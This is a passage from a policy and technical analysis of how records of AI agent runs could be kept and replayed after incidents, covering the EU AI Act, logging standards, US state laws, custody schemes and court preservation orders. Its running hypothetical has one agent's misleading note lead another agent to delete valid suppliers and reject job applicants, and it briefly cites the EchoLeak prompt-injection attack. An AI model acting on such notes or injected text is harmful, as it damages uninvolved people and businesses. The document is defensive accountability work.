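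One reason given in the amendment for the delay is that technical standards were late. These standards are voluntary under EU law, but once the Commission lists one in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Most companies will probably log what the standard specifies, so its definition of a relevant event may have more practical effect than Article 12.

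Two standards on logging are in preparation. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. Companies are supposed to use it together with a risk management system. The European one, prEN 18229-1, is meant for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard provides the technical foundation, while the European one connects it to the AI Act and maps its clauses to the legal requirements.

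Neither standard was final in June 2026, when Smith wrote. ISO and IEC members had voted on an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), and it has since become a final draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute's project page, also lists the European edition as a final draft. The other standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), is further behind. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is forecast for 30 May 2027, which would leave companies about six months before the first deadline.

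The European draft is built around the concept of an event. It links its general requirements to levels of traceability, then sets rules for deciding which events to log. It groups events by purpose: analysing hazardous situations, spotting substantial modifications, monitoring after sale, and helping the deployer monitor the system. These are the purposes of Article 12 in slightly different words. A company must also keep reassessing which events it logs. Separate rules cover storage, retention, protection and privacy.

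As in the Act, only remote biometric identification has its own part, with headings for the input data and the reference database. Agents have no such part. The approach starts from hazards, so what is logged depends on what the company's risk analysis has foreseen. An analysis of B would surely include the deletion of valid suppliers, but it might well omit the possibility that B trusts another agent's note. The log would then contain a detailed record of the harm but very little about its cause.

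### Serious incidents

Article 73 requires the system provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's draft guidance on this duty (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vague about when an incident counts as serious.

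The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. That limit drops to 10 days if someone died and 2 days in the most disruptive cases. The provider may send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

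A provider with poor logs may find it hard to tell whether its agent caused an incident. The Act accepts a reasonable likelihood that it did, which is sensible for a warning system. But a provider can therefore meet the reporting deadline without ever being able to test its explanation.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system while investigating in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring providers to preserve evidence after an incident. If B were high-risk, its provider could not rewrite the system prompt as an experiment and leave the authorities with the new version, but it could still run tests on a copy.

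The protection has serious gaps for replay. It covers the AI system, and a supplier register run by another company is probably not part of that system, so nobody would have to freeze the register. It restricts investigations, and a provider might argue that an ordinary repair is not one. The provider may also alter the system once it has informed the authorities. The rule does not address the company behind the model, which could retire the model on schedule during the inquiry.

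artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the reporting duty applies, and the amendment did not postpone it. It did postpone Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. It is hard to see whom the reporting duty could bind before there are systems that legally count as high-risk, so in practice it will probably begin with the other high-risk rules.

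When the same company developed both the model and the system built on it, the European Commission's AI Office is usually the supervisor and receives the incident reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) counts this among the amendment's main changes. The AI Office may order companies to give it access to their AI systems and retain all data it considers necessary for assessing compliance. Companies that ignore such an order can be fined. Access could allow the Office's experts to rerun an agent, much as METR wanted to do after the Hugging Face attack.

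However, a retention order can preserve only what still exists. The AI Office has five years to pursue an infringement, but providers and deployers may delete logs after six months unless another obligation requires longer retention. A national authority is normally responsible for an agent that a manufacturer built on a rented model, so the new powers would not help with A and B even if they were high-risk.

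### What model providers must document

Providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" already have their own incident duty under the EU AI Act. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these providers to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible remedies. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

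The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how companies can fulfil this duty. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. For each serious incident, a signatory documents the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the available material on the model's role. It also documents a root cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The signatory keeps this documentation for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later.

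The Code's rules come closest of any in this area to requiring an explanation of why a model acted as it did. If the deletions counted as a serious incident, the inputs would include A's note. But the company gathers this information after the harm. The Code does not require it to record every run beforehand, and if some information is missing, the company may say so in its report. The Code also does not require a seed or a copy of the database, so a signatory could file an excellent description of what happened and keep it for five years without having what it needs to replay the run.

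### Reports in the United States

Two American states have passed laws on incidents with the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include loss of control over a model, if it causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

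An incident report under SB 53 must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer can write all of this without having kept any of the agent's contexts. SB 53 also requires developers who redact their published safety documents to keep the unredacted versions for five years. Those versions help with checking what a company promised, but not with rerunning an agent.

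New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. The version the legislature first passed also required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. That wording is still interesting because it judged a record by whether someone else could use it to repeat the work. However, it covered only safety tests, not the work an agent does for customers.

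### What the manufacturer would have to hold

The AI Act does not require the manufacturer to keep any logs for the supplier register, now or after December 2027. Accounting and tax law probably require it to keep invoices and contracts. These would help it re-enter the deleted suppliers, but they don't show what the register contained at 14:07.

Suppose the manufacturer used the same agents on its list of job applicants. Agent A removes duplicates, deletes some valid applications and leaves a note that older applications are inactive. Agent B then screens the remaining applicants and rejects several because of the note. Annex III lists applicant screening, so Agent B is high-risk.

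| What a counterfactual rerun of B needs | Suppliers | Job applicants, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| B's actions, in order | No duty | Relevant events, for at least six months |
| Full context, including A's note | No duty | No express duty |
| Harness code and settings | No duty | Technical documentation describes the system, but need not contain a runnable copy |
| Model identifier and sampling parameters for each call | No duty | No express duty |
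| Access to the original model | No duty | No duty |
| State of the database and workspace | No duty | No duty |

Even then, A might not be covered. The Act's preamble gives detecting duplicates among a large number of applications as an example of a narrow procedural task. If the manufacturer had set A up as a separate tool only for that purpose, the manufacturer could claim the exemption and keep no logs of A's run. The investigator would then have a list of B's actions but no record of how A misled B.

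### Should the rules ask for more?

Lawmakers have good reasons to require logs of events and leave the details open. The AI Act applies to medical devices and credit scoring as well as to agents, and many of these systems have no prompt, tools or temperature. Detailed requirements also go out of date. If the EU had required a seed and a temperature for every call in 2024, deployers of GPT-6 Astra would now have to log settings that they cannot choose and may not be able to find out. Full contexts are expensive to keep and often full of personal data, which data protection law requires companies to minimise. A short list of events is also easier to use for everyday supervision. Someone scanning it will see 38 deletions made in one afternoon, but could easily miss them in thousands of pages of prompts.

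Proportionate logging requirements are similarly appealing, because a company that uses an agent to book meeting rooms should not need to keep the same records as one that uses an agent to reject job applicants.

The weakness is that the system provider chooses which events are relevant before anything has gone wrong, and it has a reason to choose few because it may later be liable for what they reveal. The European draft's requirement to keep reassessing the events partly addresses this. After an incident involving a misleading note, a provider ought to start logging notes, though that first incident would remain unexplained. Sorting systems by use is also a poor guide to which agents will need investigating, as the supplier register shows, and it can mean that only some agents in a cooperating chain must keep logs.

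A stricter definition of an event would keep most of the benefits of an event-based rule. For agents that can take actions that are hard to undo, each model call could count as an event, and the log entry could include the text the model received and the settings that applied. Article 12 already requires traceability that suits the system's purpose, so the committee behind prEN 18229-1 could write this into the standard without changing the Act. The rule would then cover the agent that screens job applicants. Covering the purchasing department's agents would still require a new law, or a customer or insurer who insists on the rule in a contract.

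## Whether model providers or deployers should hold the records

A contract that requires full records must also specify who keeps them, and no single company sees everything. The table shows what each party could record when an agent such as B calls a model on the provider's servers.

| Data | Model provider | Deployer | Operator of a tool or database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of each call | As it arrives, plus anything the provider's servers add | As the harness sends it | Only the requests it receives |
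| Exact tokens | Yes | Usually only the text | No |
| Hidden reasoning | Yes | At most a summary and an encrypted block | No |
| Seed, generator state, effective sampling parameters | Yes | Only what it can set or the provider reports | No |
| Weights and serving build | Yes | Only labels, such as the model identifier | No |
| Harness code, permissions, approvals | Only what appears in the context | Yes | Permissions on its own system |
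| Tool calls and results | The calls, and results the harness passes on | Yes | Its own |
| Memory and shared files | Only what the agent loads into its context | Yes | Only if it hosts them |
| State of outside systems | No | Its own systems | Yes |
| Business effects | No | Yes | Changes to its own data |

The provider and the deployer both see the contexts and the visible outputs, so an investigator can compare their copies. Most other evidence of a company's mistakes is only in that company's own records. For example, only the provider has a record of any change to its serving software on the morning of the deletions, and only the manufacturer can document whether someone there switched off the approval step for deletions. Sidhu and colleagues describe signs of an incident as similarly scattered across partner companies, cloud providers and application developers, and list how to divide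 monitoring duties among them as an unsolved problem.

### Provider custody

A few large providers could log every run in one format, and small firms would not have to build their own logging systems. Providers can also compare records across customers. Suppose 300 firms use purchasing agents built on the same model, and each finds a few odd deletions and blames its own prompt. Only the provider could notice that all the deletions began on the day it installed a new serving build. Chan and colleagues give price collusion as an example of conduct that looks harmless until someone examines several agents together. They also mention that the US futures regulator collects identifiable data on large traders so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers.

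A provider's copy would also guard against tampering by the deployer. If an unpaid supplier sued and the manufacturer edited B's system prompt in its own log, comparing that log with the provider's copy would reveal the change.

An obvious objection to provider custody is that keeping so much data in one place invites abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to watch than people, because their activity passes through a central company, and that governments or the company itself could use this for surveillance. One breach could also expose the internal business of thousands of firms. The provider could reduce these risks by encrypting each customer's records with a key that only the customer holds. But it could then compare only details such as times and build numbers across customers, not the content of runs, which would remove much of the case for provider custody. Customers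 with zero data retention have already rejected provider custody.

The provider may also be at fault. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share what they learn about their own incidents, and that nobody outside checks their analyses. American federal courts offer some protection, since a judge can tell the jury to presume that electronic records a party destroyed on purpose were unfavourable to that party. But the other side must first show that the records existed.

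Even an honest provider with perfect logs could not rerun B's whole afternoon, because it never sees the register itself.

### Deployer custody

The deployer has reason to keep the records because it chose the agent's task, granted its permissions and has duties to the employees and customers whose data the agent handles. If the deployer keeps them, that data stays where it already was. Its investigator can start replaying an incident the same day without asking anyone's permission, and the provider's deletion schedule doesn't affect the records.

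Small firms may log badly, however. With the default settings of Amazon's Bedrock or OpenTelemetry, a firm that has never thought about incidents will probably have little more than model names, times and token counts. Better defaults would help more than guidance. Chan and colleagues suggest modeling tools that identify agents on Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that did much to spread encrypted connections by issuing free website certificates automatically. A harness with full recording on by default could similarly make detailed logs more common, although contexts cost more to store than certificates.

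Deployers cannot read OpenAI's hidden reasoning, but they can still preserve it by saving the encrypted block that OpenAI returns. After an incident, OpenAI could decrypt the block for an investigator, so it would not need to store its own copy of the reasoning. It would, however, have to keep the old keys and agree to use them, and it has no obligation to do either.

Deployers can also be at fault, which gives them a strong incentive to discard logs that implicate their own staff and produce only those that point to a fault in the model. Chan and colleagues suggest that courts deciding liability could count good record-keeping in favour of users who run their own agents. This would reward firms for keeping logs before they know whom the logs will implicate, but it would not stop a firm from deleting an embarrassing entry afterwards.

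### Split custody under a shared run identifier

In split custody, each company keeps the data that only it can see. The harness generates a long random number when a run starts and sends it, with a step number, in every model call and tool call. Each recipient files its record under those two numbers, so the records can be matched. For step 40 of B's run, the manufacturer could then supply the context and approval settings, the provider could supply the serving build and generator state, and the database operator could supply the state of the register just before the request.

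Little of this requires new technology. Ezell and colleagues note that users who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which the company uses to find the relevant logs. Many web services already pass along a trace number in a standard format, W3C's Trace Context, to follow one request through several systems. Each company would still have to promise to store the number and keep the record it identifies.

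Runs A and B also show a gap in the scheme. They have separate identifiers, and only a file links them. Unless the workspace saves the identifier of the run that wrote each version of a file, an investigator could have a perfect record of B's run and still not know where the note came from. The identifier has to be attached to the data that agents write as well as to their calls.

Splitting custody also makes it more likely that a necessary part of the record will be lost. Suppose four companies each hold one necessary part, and each has a 90 per cent chance of still having it when an investigator asks for it. If the losses are independent, all four parts survive with a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. A second copy of one part, kept elsewhere with the same reliability, raises that part's chance of survival from 90 to 99 per cent. The manufacturer should therefore keep the contexts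 and outputs even if the provider has them too.

Someone must also stop the records from being deleted in time. A hold request needs only the run identifier and a date, so the recipient doesn't have to learn what went wrong. The recipient can ignore the request unless a contract or legal order requires compliance.

### An independent holder

If neither party is trustworthy enough, a third could keep encrypted copies. The harness would encrypt each record before sending it, so the holder could not read it. The parties could then divide the key by a method called secret sharing. They treat the key s as the starting point of a random line,

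f(x) = s + ax (mod p)

where a is a random number and p a large prime. The deployer receives the point f(1), the provider f(2) and a regulator f(3). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, while one point alone reveals nothing about it. The manufacturer could not block an investigation that the provider and the regulator both wanted, and the provider could not block one that the manufacturer and the regulator wanted.

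The same rule lets two parties open the third's confidential data against its will. Chan and colleagues mention data trusts, in which users or their accountable representatives decide how others may use the data. Such a trust could hold one of the shares, but it would still need funding. If it relied on fees from model providers, it would have much the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by its clients. According to Ezell and colleagues, no dedicated secure system for sharing detailed incident data exists yet.

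A cheaper option is to deposit only a hash commitment:

c = SHA-256(r ∥ record)

Here r is a long random number that the harness stores with the record, and ∥ means concatenation. The holder receives c and notes the time. Because r is secret, nobody can recover a short entry, such as a supplier number, by hashing every possibility, as they could with the plain hashes in Sharif's log format. When the manufacturer later produces the record and r, anyone can check that the record has not changed since the deposit.

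The harness can share r, the random value used in its commitment, with the provider so that both deposit a commitment to the same request. If the commitments match, neither the deployer nor the provider can later present a different context. If they differ, something altered the request on the way, perhaps an intermediary that drops settings. Both must hash the request as the harness sent it, because the provider's servers may add text afterwards.

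A commitment cannot restore a lost record, but it proves that the record existed, and a court needs that proof before it can hold the loss against someone. A commitment also gives no protection against a log that was false from the start. If the harness never recorded that B opened the note, the commitment preserves that omission.

### Hosted, self-run and chained agents

For B, which calls a hosted model, the records are best divided by sensitivity. The manufacturer keeps the text: contexts, outputs, tool results and the encrypted reasoning. It also keeps copies of the workspace and, by agreement with the database company, of the register. The provider keeps a short technical entry for each call, with the serving build, the effective settings and the generator state. That entry contains no customer text, so the objection about concentrated data mostly no longer applies, and even customers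 who refuse to have their prompts stored might accept it. The provider would also deposit a commitment to each entry, because nobody else can check what it later claims about its own servers.

If the manufacturer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the company that trained the model can't hold the records because it sees none of the model's use. The manufacturer can assemble a better replay record than any customer of a hosted model, including the weights and the random draws. But no one else has a copy of the contexts, and a company that may have caused the harm holds all the evidence, so an outside commitment is more valuable here than in any other case.

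Getting such deployers to keep records at all is difficult. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could ask customers with very large deployments for proof that they keep logs or use similar measures, and that tool operators could turn away agents without identifiers. A firm with its own hardware avoids the first check, and an agent that clicks through a website like a person may avoid the second. Chan and colleagues also fear that monitoring cloud companies' customers would amount to monitoring much of society, since a handful of companies dominate cloud computing.

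Incidents are even harder to replay when they involve a chain of agents from several firms. Suppose a data-cleaning company's agent reviews the supplier register overnight, asks an accounting firm's agent for the order dates, and sends B a list of inactive suppliers. Each firm sees only the messages that enter or leave its own systems, and the three agents may run on three providers' models. If providers held the records, they could link the runs only if all three agents used the same provider. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety policies of eleven AI developers and found explicit measures for downstream attribution only at Microsoft and NVIDIA. NVIDIA's measure is a watermark in its models' outputs, which could show that an NVIDIA model produced a text but would not lead an investigator to the logs of the firm that used the model.

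Split custody at least allows the firms to test the chain without opening their systems to each other. If the message m is the only thing that passes from the first agent to B, then

P(harm | input) = Σₘ P(m | input) × P(harm | m)

The data-cleaning company reruns its agent and reports how often it sends each message. The manufacturer reruns B on each message and reports how often B deletes valid records. Suppose the company's agent calls active suppliers inactive in 80 per cent of reruns with the faulty order dates and in 10 per cent with corrected ones, and B deletes valid records in 70 per cent of reruns after such a message and in 5 per cent otherwise. The probability of harm is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.57 with the faulty dates and 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.115 with the corrected ones.

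The calculation fails if the agents also share a database, because the first agent can then influence B without sending a message. It also relies on each firm to report its own reruns honestly, though both have a stake in the result.

### Flight recorders and crash recorders

Other industries settled some of these questions long ago. Chan and colleagues cite the US flight recorder rule as an example of established logging practice. Cars have event data recorders, which store speed, braking and similar data from the seconds around a collision.

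| | Aircraft in the United States | Cars in the United States | Cars in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must fit the recorder | The operator, in airliners and many other large aircraft | Nobody, but a federal rule sets what a recorder must store if the carmaker fits one | The carmaker, in all new cars since July 2024 |
| Who owns or controls the data | The operator, until investigators take the recorder | The owner or lessee of the car | The regulation names no owner and requires anonymous data |
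| Who may read it | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) after an accident, with help from companies it admits | Those with the owner's consent, courts, safety investigators and a few others | National authorities, for accident research and analysis |

Aviation offers the most useful model. An American airline normally holds its own flight recordings, but after an accident it must preserve them until the NTSB takes over. The NTSB uses engineers from the airline and the aircraft's manufacturer, even though both companies may be at fault, but it directs their work and excludes their lawyers and insurers. If an AI agent incident similarly triggered an immediate hold on the records and a handover, it would matter less whether the provider or the deployer kept them day to day.

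The comparison fails in three ways. People notice a crash immediately, but the manufacturer discovered its missing suppliers days later, when a recorder that overwrites old data might already have erased B's run. An aircraft carries its recorders on board, whereas a recorder in B's harness would miss the serving build and could store the hidden reasoning only in encrypted form. An EU car can keep its data anonymous because speed and braking reveal little about the driver, but B's context is full of company names and employees' instructions.

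An investigator who has B's complete log still needs the model for a counterfactual rerun, and the company that owns the model can refuse to provide it. Plane crash investigations don't have this problem, because nobody expects to put the same pilot back in the same cockpit a hundred times. Once the NTSB has the flight recorders, it has most of what they can offer. Agents also have no equivalent of the NTSB, a permanent public body with the power to take the evidence and the staff to understand it. Ezell and colleagues doubt that the regulators who receive confidential incident data will always have the expertise to analyse it.

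Aviation rules also protect the people recorded. The NTSB may not release cockpit sound recordings to the public, and the American aviation regulator does not use them to penalise pilots. Ezell and colleagues report that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting AI incidents, so similar protection might lead them to keep fuller logs. But an unpaid supplier wants compensation as well as lessons from the incident, and a log that claimants could not use would do little to help it recover its money.

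### How investigators get access

A court can order the disclosure of some of these records. American federal procedure lets a party inspect, test and sample electronic material under the other side's control, and a judge might extend that to running a model on altered contexts. A provider would probably object that this exposes trade secrets. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, if a defendant ignores a court's order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. But only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help the manufacturer.

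Access to the records can be partial. Chan and colleagues distinguish how detailed the data is (totals, records without names, or identifiable records) from how much of it is shared (everything, the results of approved searches, or particular records for which the investigator gives a compelling reason). An outside adjudicator could approve requests for identifiable data. For B, the investigator could ask the provider for the technical entries of one run, with no other customer's data, and would need an adjudicator only if the provider refused.

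Most access to frontier models is now negotiated. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. In July, METR had published proposals on what access outside investigators might need after an agent misbehaves. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR publishes its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

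OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

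Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish information from its discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

METR's part of the OpenAI agreement comes closest to replay. METR may sample from saved versions of a model at different stages of its largest reinforcement learning run, read records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and design its own experiments. With a recorded context and the model that produced the answer, METR could in principle rerun a call, exactly or with one change. But this access covers only one training run, chosen in advance. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announced terms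 give a customer's investigator a right to rerun the customer's own incident. METR's staff at Anthropic may examine incidents, but they do so for METR's assessments, not for an injured customer.

Permission to inspect records also may not include permission to publish them. Two days before Anthropic's announcement, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that both companies had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned how far AI speeds up the company's research, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a list of what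 it could not discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot check it.

British Members of Parliament have since tried to see the missing parts. Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the material could accelerate other developers, but conceded that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. Since even a parliamentary committee had to ask twice, a manufacturer with a damaged supplier register should not rely on a provider to share records voluntarily.

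The manufacturer has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. It could require the provider to stop deleting a run's records on receiving a notice with that run's identifier, and then to run a fixed number of contexts on the same model and build. The provider would not have to hand over its weights or serving software. Because the provider may have something to lose from the results, the investigator should send the contexts with A's note and those with the neutral note in random order and without labels. The investigator should also mix in some contexts whose usual outcome is known from earlier tests.

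## Personal and confidential data in full records

The contexts in such a test may contain a lot of information about people who have nothing to do with the dispute. A chat log holds what the user typed and what the model answered, whereas an agent's context also holds whatever the agent read while working. The employee who started B typed a single sentence, but to prepare the price review, B might have searched the purchasing department's mailbox, opened a few contracts and loaded a configuration file with the password to the supplier register.

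Suppose one of the deleted suppliers is Maria Keller, who runs a small metal workshop. B's search returned an email in which she told the buyer that she was having chemotherapy and would take orders again in June. Keller never used the agent and doesn't know it exists. Because the harness resends the history with each call, a log of full contexts could contain forty copies of her email.

The EchoLeak attack on Copilot raises the same difficulty, because a faithful rerun would need both the malicious email and the confidential messages the attacker was after.

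Sidhu and colleagues propose that companies monitor user data only with the users' informed consent or after rigorous anonymisation. The employee's consent does not cover Keller, and no company can ask for consent from everyone whose data might appear in a mailbox.

### What data protection law allows

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the personal data in B's records, even though the AI Act's logging rules do not apply to B. The GDPR's minimisation principle requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is needed for its purpose. Its storage limitation principle allows a company to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, "You don't retain the data for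 longer than you need it for." People can also demand that a company erase their data, for example when the company no longer needs it.

All of this depends on why the manufacturer keeps B's contexts. If it keeps them to manage its purchases, it doesn't need Keller's email once the price review is over. If it keeps them to explain any harm the agent causes, it can't tell in advance which text it will need, and it could argue that a log without A's note is not "adequate" for that purpose. But a purpose this broad would justify keeping everything, so a regulator would probably want the manufacturer to show why a smaller record or a shorter period wouldn't be enough. The GDPR has a stricter rule for health data such as Keller's diagnosis, which can't be used unless a specific exception applies.

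A company may refuse to erase personal data that it needs to comply with EU or national law, or to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. For the agent that screens job applicants, the AI Act's duty to keep logs would be a reason to refuse, but only for the events the Act requires to be logged, which may not include full contexts. For the supplier register, the manufacturer would have to rely on the exception for legal claims. That is easy once Keller threatens to sue over lost orders, but harder before anyone has noticed the deletions, when a claim is only a remote possibility. If companies could keep everything in case of a lawsuit, little would remain of the right to erasure.

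Keller may want the email kept rather than erased. If the manufacturer no longer needs it but she needs it for her own claim, she can demand that the manufacturer keep it and stop using it for anything else.

### Zero data retention

Some customers avoid part of the problem through zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their inputs and outputs after answering. Writing as OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025) said in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the company never logs these customers' inputs and outputs. He said it also does not keep them as "application state", the stored conversation that later calls can build on.

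According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic offered this only to approved customers in 2025. Google's cloud customers had to arrange the equivalent themselves that year by turning off a short-term cache and applying for an exemption from Google's abuse-detection logs. These terms change often and can differ between features of the same service, so a deployer has to check its own contract.

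"Zero" refers to the content. A provider still has to count tokens for billing, so it probably keeps the account, time, model and token count. Anthropic's terms in 2025 also let it keep the results of its automated safety checks. Both companies made an exception for storage that the law requires.

Under zero data retention, an investigator can't use the provider's copy of the contexts to check whether a deployer edited its own log. The provider also can't search past runs for the same failure at other customers. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible in these cases, but they think strict eligibility rules could at least prevent customers likely to misuse a model from getting zero data retention.

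The deployer can make up for much of this. Since the provider stores no conversation, the harness has to send the whole context with every call, and it can save a copy each time. The hidden reasoning may also be recoverable. Bolin writes that OpenAI keeps a zero-retention customer's decryption key, though not its data, so OpenAI could still decrypt a block that the customer had saved. But if the manufacturer logs only model names and token counts, then under zero data retention the investigator can see that a call was made at 14:07, but no one will have its text.

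### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A court can order a provider to stop deleting logs, as one did to OpenAI in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a dozen similar cases were combined with it in a Manhattan court in April 2025. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence that it reproduced their work.

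Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. In January 2025, she asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI replied that many privacy laws also provide for deletion. By May, it still had not said whether it would preserve such chats without a court order. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, then required OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

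According to Lightcap, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as companies that used OpenAI's API without zero data retention. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions. An agent like B on an ordinary account would therefore have fallen under the order, and OpenAI might have had to keep Keller's email because of a newspaper's copyright claim. OpenAI stored the data it kept under the order in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

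OpenAI (2025) formally objected that June, arguing that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified it. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, thought OpenAI might also lose paying customers to providers that could still keep their deletion promises. OpenAI also faced conflicting laws. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers duties under EU or member state law, so an American order does not by itself justify keeping a European user's deleted chats.

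The two sides agreed to end the arrangement, and the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from the duty to keep new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to almost 90 website domains that the publishers had named. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, a law firm's commentary, advises companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. For agents, the ability to pause deletion for a single run would be even more useful.

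### Twenty million conversations

The parties then fought over a sample of older chats. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The final sample was 20 million, which OpenAI drew at random from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample excluded business, education and API customers.

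OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99 per cent of these chats had nothing to do with the claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. It offered to search for conversations that involved the publishers and hand over only those. In January 2026, district judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's rejection of this proposal and also rejected the privacy objection (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). An incident investigator would have a similar reason to refuse such an offer, because the company under investigation would be choosing the evidence.

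OpenAI had delivered the sample in December after using an AI tool to remove names and other details. The tool made over 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called this "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work with fewer redactions (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). OpenAI delivered a second version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In their request for sanctions against OpenAI, the publishers allege that even this version concealed many of their own names and web domains, which made it hard to search for their articles (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

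In the same filing, the publishers say that OpenAI had already deleted over a million of the selected conversations, about 5 per cent, and replaced them with others. They say it replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. People who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall may be more likely than others to delete their chats, in which case the substitutes would make the practice look rarer than it was. OpenAI told the court in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices, as Mealey's' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports.

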